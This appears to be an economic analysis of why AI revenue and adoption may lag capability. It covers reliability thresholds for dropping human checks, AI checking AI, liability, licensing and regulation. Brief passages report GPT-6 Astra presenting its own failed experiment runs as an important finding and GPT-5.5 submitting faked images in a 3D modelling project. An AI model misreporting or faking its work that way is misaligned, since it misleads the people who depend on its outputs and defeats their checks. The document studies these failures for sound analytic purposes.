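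The returns are hard to see in other analyses too. In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of around 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, 2026). In October, the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" outside the big technology companies (Lichtenberg, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026). Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in national data that AI companies have grown extremely fast while the effect on overall productivity still appears small (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

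AI companies' revenue can still grow fast during a productivity dip because they charge for use, whether or not it benefits the customer. Semafor, for example, relays a report that Amazon employees gave the company's own AI agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores. Yu and colleagues also find no link between AI adoption and capital spending, probably because most firms buy AI as a service and treat it as a running cost. Buying it this way lets firms start without a large upfront investment.

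But slow reorganization can still delay revenue, because firms use much more AI once they have rebuilt their work around it. Suppose the firm with 100 workers pays an AI company $100,000 a year while it redesigns its processes and $600,000 a year afterwards. The AI company has a paying customer from the first month, but it doesn't start earning the other $500,000 a year until three years later. Makers of electric motors also sold far more to a factory once it had reorganized.

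Firms may also lose patience before the gains arrive. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), the bank's analyst Jim Covello argues that businesses buying AI have yet to show a return on it, and that "at some point you got to make money". Elsewhere he advises them to "slow down now so you can speed up later", but Goldman Sachs also quotes him conceding that executives are under immense pressure to show a strong AI story. That pressure keeps budgets up for now, but it could weaken quickly if a few prominent companies cut their spending and their share prices didn't suffer.

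The companies that spend the most on AI have the most reason to cut back. The median company spends $144 per employee a year, too little for most managers to worry about, while a company in the top tenth spends $7,800 per employee ($650 a month). If that company halved its AI budget, AI companies would lose as much revenue as they get from 27 median companies of the same size.

Such cuts are less of a threat in a takeoff lasting months than they would be over several years. Few firms would finish reorganizing in that time, so managers would have little evidence about returns. They would have to decide how much AI to buy based on what they expected it to do, and visible monthly improvements in AI systems could raise those expectations long before profits rose.

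## How reliable must AI be before a firm stops checking its work?

A firm saves money by not checking AI work when the errors that checking would catch cost less than the checking itself. In the worked example below, this happens once the AI is right about 98.4% of the time. The best models of late 2026 come close to this on short, simple questions but are far below it on whole projects. AI companies can still earn money from less reliable models, because firms can profit from using them if they check the work. But checking takes staff time, which reduces what a firm saves and limits how much extra work it can take on.

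### The reliability threshold

Suppose an insurer pays an employee H to process a claim. It could instead pay c for AI to process the claim and v for an employee to check the result, and have the employee redo the claim if the AI got it wrong. Or it could skip the check and lose L each time an error gets through. If the AI is right with probability p, the average costs are:

**employee alone: H**

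**AI with checking: c + v + (1 − p)H**

**AI without checking: c + (1 − p)L**

Skipping the check is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than v + (1 − p)H. As long as an error costs more than redoing the claim, this rearranges to:

**p > 1 − v/(L − H)**

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold. If an employee costs $100 per claim, the AI $2, a check $30 and an uncaught error $2,000, the threshold is 1 − 30/1,900, or about 98.4%. (All the numbers are invented.)

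| AI's success rate | Employee alone | AI with checking | AI without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $82 | $1,002 |
| 90% | $100 | $42 | $202 |
| 99% | $100 | $33 | $22 |
| 99.9% | $100 | $32.10 | $4 |

At 90% reliability, skipping the check would make a claim almost five times as expensive, while at 99% it would save a third of the cost. But the insurer has reason to buy AI long before it can stop checking, because AI with checking costs less than the employee once p exceeds (c + v)/H, which is 32% here.

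Raising the AI's success rate by one percentage point saves a firm $20 per claim if it has stopped checking the AI's work, compared with $1 if it still checks. An AI company could therefore charge a lot for small improvements in reliability when reliability is already high.

The threshold varies greatly with the cost of an error. If an error costs $200, the insurer can stop checking once the AI is right 70% of the time, but if it costs $20,000, the AI has to be right 99.85% of the time. More expensive checks lower the threshold. If a check costs $60 instead of $30, the insurer does better to skip it once the AI is right 96.8% of the time. A firm may therefore stop checking because checks are expensive, even if the AI isn't especially reliable.

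The formula assumes that the checker catches every error, employees make none, every error costs the same and the firm knows p. If the checker catches only 70% of errors, the check is worth less and the threshold falls to 97.7%. Unequal losses raise the threshold, because a firm that a single error could bankrupt should keep checking even when skipping the check is cheaper on average. L includes only the losses that the firm itself bears, which depend partly on who is legally liable for errors.

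### How a firm learns the success rate

The insurer can estimate p only by checking a sample of the AI's work. If it checks 190 claims and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the AI is above the threshold. But a system that is right 99% of the time, and therefore good enough, has only about a 15% chance of getting through 190 claims without an error. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a system is good enough, the insurer would have to check roughly 2,500 claims, which would cost $75,000 at $30 each.

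A large insurer can quickly collect a sample of 2,500 claims, but a law firm that works on 20 mergers a year could never collect a sample that large. The law firm has to rely on other firms' experience or keep checking the AI's work.

In a takeoff, the evidence would also go out of date. A new model may fail on different claims than the old one, so the insurer has to test it again. If a better model came out every month, many firms would either keep using one they had already tested or check the new one's work for most of the time they used it.

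### Errors over many steps

Most office tasks have many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability s and failures are independent, a task with n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. A 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 95% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. To complete the task 98.4% of the time, the AI could fail at only about one step in 3,100.

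The calculation is too pessimistic if the AI can notice and fix its own mistakes. If it fixes nine out of ten mistakes, a failure rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and the fifty-step task succeeds 95% of the time. A coding agent can do this when a program crashes, because it sees the error message and can try again. Mistakes are much harder to fix after an irreversible step, such as paying the wrong person.

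The formula is also inaccurate when failures cluster in the same attempts. An AI system that misreads its instructions may get most of the fifty steps wrong in one attempt and all of them right in the next. It could still average 99% success per step, but it would complete the whole task more than 61% of the time.

### When AI does only part of a job

Economists use similar arithmetic in Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others, so one failed step can make the whole product worthless. Imas applies this to jobs in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, pointing out that a cook has to follow every step of a recipe, not just most of them.

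In this model, better machines make the remaining human steps more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor on this point. Suppose a product needs five steps, each with a quality of 0.9. If a worker raises the quality of one step to 0.95, the product's quality rises by 3.3 percentage points. If machines had already raised the other four steps to 0.99, the same improvement would add 4.8 points.

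Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the rest. Suppose a worker divides a 40-hour week equally between four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and ten hours' work has a quality of 1. The table gives the quality that AI needs on the next task for the handover to raise the value of the week's work, ignoring what the AI costs. (The example is invented.)

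| Tasks AI already does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | AI quality needed on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.42 |
| One | 13.3 | 0.59 |
| Two | 20 | 1 |
| Three | 40 | 4 |

AI can take over the first task even if it does it less than half as well as the worker, because the worker then has time to do the other three better. The last task is hard to take over because the worker now spends the whole week on it. In practice, each extra hour improves the work less than the one before, so the requirement would be lower than 4, but it would still rise with each task handed over.

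Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while AI does only part of their jobs. Common measures of a job's exposure to AI add up the tasks AI could do, which overstates job losses if the tasks depend on each other. Even if AI improves smoothly, a firm may have to automate several tasks together before automating any of them is profitable. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result for neighboring steps in a workflow, where the gains come only once AI is good enough to make longer automated chains worthwhile.

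AI revenue from a given job could therefore grow slowly for some time and then jump. A takeoff might bring many jobs to that point within the same few months, although firms would still need time to find out.

### How reliable current AI is

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. The paper calculated that the same models would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, 85.8% of the time on average.

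Small differences between models grow quickly when every answer must be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

The results probably understate how well these models handle simple questions in general, because the test includes only questions that at least one older model had failed. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. An insurer might therefore be able to stop checking typed claims well before it can stop checking claims that depend on photographs.

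Firms can sometimes make AI more reliable by paying for it to reason longer. On mathematical and rule-following questions, more reasoning raised one Google model's score on the stricter standard from 55.1% to 97.5%. On visual questions, it added only about three points.

AI succeeds much less often on longer tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take professionals several hours, and the best listed model completes 75.5% of them. Mercor supplies experts to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether AI can operate a computer.

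In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks of the kind its employees do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) found that the leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI applies to its staff, but that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of their submissions.

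In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's overall AI capability index, yet met the employee standard on any task. Epoch AI therefore still could not hand over any of these tasks without checking the result.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, all real commissions from the freelancing site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, according to the Chinese news article *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026).

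Claude Fable 5, which set that record, had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. It finished only 218 of the projects before US export controls interrupted the test. Even if it had failed all the others, it would still have led with 14.6%. Anthropic has released two newer versions.

A success rate of 16.1% is probably too low for AI to save money, even if the firm checks its work. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. If the AI costs $150 per project and checking costs 30% of the project's price, as in the insurance example, the AI has to succeed 55% of the time to cost no more than hiring a freelancer. The break-even rate could be lower if the freelancer who redoes a failed project can reuse part of the AI's attempt.

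| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | A right answer to one simple question | 97.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Humanity's First Exam, consistency | 16 right answers in a row | 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| APEX-Agents | Completing a professional task of several hours | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| Epoch AI's staff work, November 2026 | Meeting the employee standard on a whole task | No tasks (six models) |
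| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Work that a reasonable client would accept | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5) |

METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with 50% success. That rate is far too low for unchecked work. If failures occur at a steady rate per hour of work, a system with a hypothetical ten-hour horizon would reach 98.4% success only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. However, 新智元 reports that longer tasks are harder for AI in programming, but that this pattern did not hold for the freelance projects.

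### Checking as the scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit growth once AI can do most of the work. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of checking falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The amount of work AI can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check.

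The insurance example shows the same problem on a small scale. When the AI succeeds 99% of the time, a checked claim costs $33. Even if the AI were free, the claim would still cost $31, because almost all of the cost is employees' time. The insurer's current staff could process about 3.2 times as many claims as before. To process more than that, the insurer would need more people, however many claims the AI could handle.

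Checking limits growth in the number of claims the insurer can process more than it limits the share it gives to the AI. The insurer could give the AI all of its current claims and would need less than a third of its employees' time to check the work. At 99% reliability, the AI company could charge up to $69 per claim with checking, compared with $80 without it, before employees became cheaper. Checking therefore has a modest effect on revenue from existing work, but it could limit revenue from the extra work that a takeoff makes possible.

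Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms toward using AI unchecked where it is cheap to run but its work is expensive to verify. They also expect a future shortage of people who can check that work, since junior employees become experts partly by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over. Their argument is theoretical and depends on verification remaining a human job. If AI could also check work reliably, the cost of verification would fall along with the cost of running AI.

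Some errors are harder to catch than a wrong number. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding. Only a reader who understood the setup would notice the mistake. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weaknesses of the newest models are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. If the remaining errors are subtler, the cost of checking could rise with the success rate.

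Ford's recent experience shows how much a firm may depend on experts. The carmaker has more than 1,000 AI cameras inspecting assembly lines across 33 plants. It found that they worked less well without human oversight and hired 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees (Rogelberg 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*). The veterans train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that don't work well. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it" and that Ford had given too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

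Ford has kept using the cameras, but it had the technology in place before it had enough people who could tell when the technology was wrong. The published account gives no figures for how often the cameras missed defects or how much of the veterans' time goes into AI.

Rogelberg also describes Ricoh, a digital services company that gave AI the routine work of processing insurance claims. The claims division eventually became three times as productive, but its staff fell only from 44 to 39. It paid $200,000 a month in AI fees, or about $55,000 a year for each of the original employees. An AI company can evidently earn a lot from a department that keeps nearly all its staff.

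### Why programming came first

Programmers used automated tests long before coding agents existed. A test runs a program and checks whether it works correctly, often within seconds and for almost nothing. If a check in the earlier example costs $1 instead of $30, AI is worth using once it succeeds more than 3% of the time, and the firm has no reason to stop testing until the AI is right 99.95% of the time. Cheap checks let firms profit from AI that still fails often, which helps explain why programming provides such a large share of AI revenue.

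Catalini and colleagues make the same point about early AI products. Chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code spread first, and people can judge their output in seconds. Epoch AI's one success, partly automating the making of basic charts, also fits this pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the charts right only "most of the time", but a colleague can usually tell at a glance whether one is acceptable.

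Programmers can also undo a bad change by restoring the previous version, which makes errors less harmful. AI developers can use automated tests to train their models, so easy checking probably made AI better at programming as well as easier to sell.

Tests don't remove the need for people, though. They can show that a program calculates an invoice correctly, but usually not whether it will be easy to maintain or whether the customer wanted that feature. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, cites controlled studies in which AI made individual programmers 20–56% more productive on well-defined tasks. It also cites data on more than 10,000 developers, in which completed code changes rose 98% and review time rose 91%, but the developers' organizations delivered software no faster overall.

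The review covers sources up to April 2026, so it leaves out the newest coding agents. It is still useful evidence that human checking can cancel out much of the gain from writing code faster, even though software is the field where work is easiest to check.

### People make mistakes too

A firm that expects AI to make no mistakes holds it to a higher standard than human employees meet. In Humanity's First Exam, people answered 90.8% of the final questions correctly, while the best models answered 96–98% correctly. The people worked with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without a calculator. Their score is also inflated, because the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve.

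Human error makes it easier for AI to replace an employee but barely affects the case for checking. If employees also make a $2,000 error on 2% of claims, an employee costs $140 per claim with errors included, and unchecked AI becomes cheaper at a success rate of 93.1% instead of 95.1%. The threshold for dropping the check stays at about 98.4%, because catching a $2,000 error saves nearly as much as before.

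People are useful checkers partly because they make different mistakes from AI models. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on visual questions and worst on logical ones, while the models did the reverse. Errors by different employees partly average out, but if thousands of firms use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once.

### Can AI check AI?

AI checking works well when its errors are unrelated to those of the system it checks. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time and a second system misses one in ten of its errors. If the errors are independent, only 0.5% of the results are still wrong, and the insurer could drop the human check. But if half of the errors come from blind spots that both systems share, 2.75% are still wrong, which is too many. More checkers with the same blind spots could never reduce this below 2.5%. (The numbers are invented.)

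Different models share many of their errors. In one group of questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they came from three competing companies and did well on the other three variants. Asking the same model again may help even less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries. When it got a question wrong, it almost always got it wrong on every try, so asking again would rarely expose the error.

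In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, a second AI agent reviewed each project as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections, which improved the work. But AI judges were much less reliable than human judges at deciding whether the final work was acceptable. They accepted nearly three times as many GPT-5.5 projects as human judges did, and about two and a half times as many Claude Opus 4.8 projects. If a client had relied on the AI judges, roughly two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted would not have been good enough.

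The AI judges had to open files in specialist software and examine them as a client would, which is itself difficult for current AI. 新智元 describes a 3D modeling project in which GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, and the only way to discover this was to open the 3D model and inspect its shape.

The researchers had calibrated the AI judges on older models, and the calibration failed on newer ones. During a takeoff, a firm could face the same problem every few weeks. A better AI would probably be a better checker, but the firm would need people to confirm that before relying on it.

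Automated checks are more dependable when they use information that the system being checked didn't produce. In Humanity's First Exam, AI graded short answers against known correct ones. Another AI model audited the answers marked wrong and flagged only about 3% as possibly right. An insurer could use ordinary software to compare each payment with the customer's policy. This would catch a payment above the policy's limit even if every AI model had misread the claim.

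## How do liability, licensing and regulation slow replacement?

A firm that replaces employees with AI usually stays liable to its customers for the AI's mistakes, and it can recover little from the company that made the AI. In some professions, the law requires a licensed person to do the work or approve it. But licensed workers earn only about a quarter of US wages, and few rules stop a firm from giving programming, marketing or customer service to AI. So regulation can keep AI out of large parts of the economy for years but do little to limit AI revenue over a few months, unless governments stop AI companies from releasing their models.

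### Who pays when AI makes a mistake

In the insurance example, the value of checking AI's work depended on how much of an error's cost the firm has to bear. Two cases suggest that a company that uses AI to deal with the public has to bear most of that cost.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline over wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the airline responsible for everything on its site and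 saw no reason why customers should check one part of it against another.

Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision doesn't settle whether better-prepared terms would have protected it. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. A company can afford errors of that size. If the chatbot saved C$5 of staff time per conversation (an invented figure), the savings would exceed the payouts as long as such a case came up less than once in about 160 conversations.

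The second case could prove more expensive. On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court disagreed and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google’s business activities" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google planned to appeal, according to the Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*.

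Google made the AI it was using, but most firms buy theirs, and their contracts usually prevent them from passing the loss on to the vendor. Vendors of business software typically exclude lost profits and cap their liability at about a year's fees, and the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have followed this pattern. Firms that resell AI do much the same. For example, JPMorgan leaves clients with the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

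Such a cap leaves nearly all the risk with the customer. Suppose the insurer pays $2 per claim for AI to process 10,000 claims a year unchecked, and the AI gets 99% of them right. If the 100 errors cost $200,000, a vendor whose liability is capped at a year's fees would repay at most $20,000. To cover the whole loss, the vendor would have to charge at least $22 per claim. The insurer would be no better off on average, but it would know its costs in advance.

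### Why uncertain law can deter more than a known cost

A firm can budget for a known liability. If the law is unclear, the firm may do better to wait, even when the expected cost is the same.

Suppose AI would save a firm $1 million a year for five years and costs $2 million to set up. If liability costs a known $500,000 a year, the firm gains $0.5 million in total and goes ahead. Now suppose that a court will decide in a year whether liability costs the firm nothing or $1 million a year, including for errors already made, and that the two rulings are equally likely. (The numbers are invented.)

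| | Favorable ruling | Unfavorable ruling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | +$3 million | −$2 million | +$0.5 million |
| Wait for the ruling | +$2 million | $0 | +$1 million |

Waiting is worth twice as much because the firm avoids spending $2 million on a system it may regret buying. A six-month takeoff would be over before the court ruled.

The result depends on the setup cost. If the AI cost nothing to set up, the firm would gain $2.5 million on average by starting now and $2 million by waiting. Legal uncertainty therefore deters large projects that replace whole jobs more than it deters subscriptions a firm can cancel. Competition also weakens the incentive to wait, since a firm that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

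### What insurance covers

Insurance can turn an uncertain loss into a fixed premium, but some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A firm whose policy contains such an exclusion bears the risk itself, though older policies may still cover AI losses that insurers never intended to cover.

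Specialists have started to sell the missing cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Such a policy doesn't necessarily cover every mistake, since a chatbot that was expected to get 5% of answers wrong can do so without performing worse than expected.

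Insurers set premiums from past losses, which would be a poor guide to the newest model's risks during a takeoff. They also rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated, which may not hold if many customers use the same model. Insurance would probably be scarcest and most expensive while AI was improving fastest. This would hold back small firms more than large ones, which can bear many losses without insurance.

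### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products and, according to a summary by the European Parliament, extends the definition of a product to software. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's legal news item *EU*. The directive has been in force since December 2024, but it applies only to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier.

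The directive will do little for a firm that loses money because an AI agent does office work badly. ActuIA explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for lost money. A patient injured by faulty medical software could seek compensation under the directive, but an insurer whose AI overpaid a hundred claims would have to rely on its contract with the seller.

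The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered more of these cases. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility between the companies that build, adapt and use an AI system. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the directive, and one Green member wants AI to be treated like other products, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

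The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how firms use AI but doesn't decide who must compensate whom for harm. Its strictest duties for users apply to "high-risk" purposes, such as choosing job applicants, judging who gets credit and marking exams. Most programming, marketing and customer service falls outside the high-risk list. Firms using a high-risk system must have a competent person oversee it, keep its records and tell employees when it affects them. Under the original law, most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company selling hiring software thus learned less than nine months before the deadline that it might get another sixteen months.

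US courts mostly judge AI cases under ordinary state rules on contracts, negligence and defective products. Members of Congress have proposed several changes, but none has become law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on who pays |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Adopted; applies to products marketed after December 8 | AI developers and sellers pay for harm to people, but not for lost money |
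| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn; lawmakers split over reviving it | None |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers would pay for unintended actions by their models against third parties |
| US CLAIM Act | Proposal | Third parties could sue AI developers more easily |
| US AI LEAD Act | Proposal | People harmed by AI could bring federal product liability claims |

The SAFE AI Act has the most ambitious liability rules of the recent bills. It would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The draft would also let states pass stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A firm that operates in many states could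 therefore still face several different laws.

The CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and the AI LEAD Act (summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee) are bills aimed at the companies that make AI. If Congress passed them, vendors would probably raise their prices, but customers would have less to fear from lawsuits by injured third parties. More liability for developers could therefore speed up adoption. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety advocacy group, goes further by exempting firms that merely use AI and voiding contracts that make them cover a leading developer's liability.

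Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that other lawmakers, from both parties in the Senate, called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced AI when someone misuses it. A firm planning its first AI agents can't tell which approach will win, and that uncertainty makes waiting attractive.

### Licenses and human sign-off

Licensing limits who may do a job, regardless of how well others could do it. US states let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs or represent clients in court, and public companies need an independent accounting firm to audit their annual accounts. These rules usually let professionals use AI but hold them responsible for the result. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT.

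Requiring human sign-off costs a company far less than banning the AI. If the law required an employee to check every claim even when the AI was right 99.9% of the time, the insurer would still save $68 of a possible $96 per claim, so it would still buy the AI. Like any checking, the rule mainly limits extra work, because there are only so many licensed people to sign off on it.

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling and other administrative work. An AI company can therefore sell to Illinois therapists but can't legally replace them, even if its product becomes better at therapy than they are.

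In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones, such as strong painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI may act alone. If doctors accepted all 250, Utah could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.2%. That is strong enough evidence for a routine renewal, and a busy service could collect it within days.

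### How much of the economy needs a license

A little over a fifth of employed people in the US hold a license, and they earn very roughly 30% more than other workers, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys. If those figures are 22% and 30%, license holders receive about 27% of wages.

Licensing is the main obstacle to AI in only part of that 27%. Many license holders are nurses, electricians or hairdressers, whose physical work a software agent couldn't do anyway. Others, such as lawyers and doctors, can hand over drafting and paperwork while keeping the decisions. Other rules also apply to unlicensed jobs. A US loan officer's assistant may need no license, but the bank must still give a rejected applicant specific reasons.

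Even if licensing kept AI out of all 27%, the remaining 73% would still be a large market for AI companies. If the US share held worldwide, unlicensed workers would earn about $36 trillion a year, roughly 180 times current spending on generative AI. Licensing therefore can't explain why AI does so little of the world's work today.

### How long proof takes

For drugs, much of the delay comes from testing them on people. Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that it had started Phase 3, the final stage of testing, for rentosertib, a lung-scarring drug it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if the trial goes well. A standard review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, takes about ten months. Even if the FDA decided instantly, approval would take more than two years,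 because researchers must recruit patients and follow a disease that worsens slowly.

Better AI could find more drugs and perhaps design shorter trials, but it can't make the patients' lungs change faster. The delay affects the drug company's sales much more directly than the AI company's, because a drug company pays for AI during research, years before it can sell the drug. But the drug company will pay less for extra drug candidates if it can't afford to test them.

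Waymo's experience shows that regulators can restrict a service despite its good safety record. On November 11, 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) cites the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

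The ban may be reasonable. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public only in late 2025, so most of those miles were probably on slower roads. Driving around a police roadblock is also dangerous in a way that an average crash rate may not capture, and every Waymo car could have the same fault. But regulators often judge a machine by its worst behavior and people by their individual records, and California didn't ban all human drivers from freeways when some of them did worse.

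The ban took effect immediately and led Waymo to pause its freeway rides nationwide. The company kept most of its business because city rides continued, at more than half a million a week.

### Cowen's slow sectors

The economist Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that much of the economy will hold AI back however good it becomes. He points out that a large part of output comes from inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidize. As an example, he suggests that AI optimists watch a university's faculty senate in session. Government offices, public schools and much of health care fit the description. Together, government, education and health care make up about a third of the US economy.

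Sectors such as education and health care adopt AI slowly partly because they face little competitive pressure to cut costs. A shop that doesn't cut its costs may lose customers to one that does, but a school district keeps its pupils and tax revenue either way, and patients rarely choose a hospital for its price. Managers who adopt AI in these sectors may take the blame if it fails and gain little if it works.

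Cowen adds that the slow sectors become more important as the others improve, which economists call cost disease. Suppose AI does nothing for a third of the economy and makes the rest ten times as productive. If people keep buying the two kinds of output in the same proportions, the economy can produce only 2.5 times as much as before, and the unimproved sectors will use 83% of all labor and other resources. Even if AI made the rest of the economy infinitely productive, total output could at most triple.

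He gives drug approval as an example of a bottleneck. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how many the FDA approves. He guesses that AI will raise economic growth by half a percentage point a year, and stresses that he isn't pessimistic about the technology itself.

Cowen's argument about economic growth is much weaker when applied to AI revenue. The combined revenue run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about twentyfold between the end of 2024, shortly before he wrote, and October 2026. That growth didn't require hospitals or government offices to adopt AI quickly, and much of it came from programming, which needs no license.

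Once AI companies had sold most of what they could to software firms, banks and retailers, further growth would depend on slow sectors such as schools and hospitals. AI companies are unlikely to reach that point in a takeoff lasting months.

### Governments can change the pace

Regulators can approve products much faster when a government wants them to. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their COVID-19 vaccine in late July 2020 and received US emergency authorization on December 11, less than five months later. Regulators had made the vaccine a priority, and the virus was spreading so quickly that the trial soon had enough cases to compare. A trial for a slow disease such as lung scarring wouldn't produce results that quickly, but a trial of AI in office work might, because AI can process thousands of test cases in a day.

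A government that saw AI improving every month might also want to slow it down. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, officials would test models before companies used or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones. Officials could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues describe another bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require approval before any advanced model is released. They think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

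Blocking a model's release would limit revenue far more abruptly than liability or licensing, because customers in every industry would lose access to the new model at once. A block could also come soon enough to affect a short takeoff. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, but the power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately.

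## Does slow adoption show that firms are slow, or that AI is not good enough?

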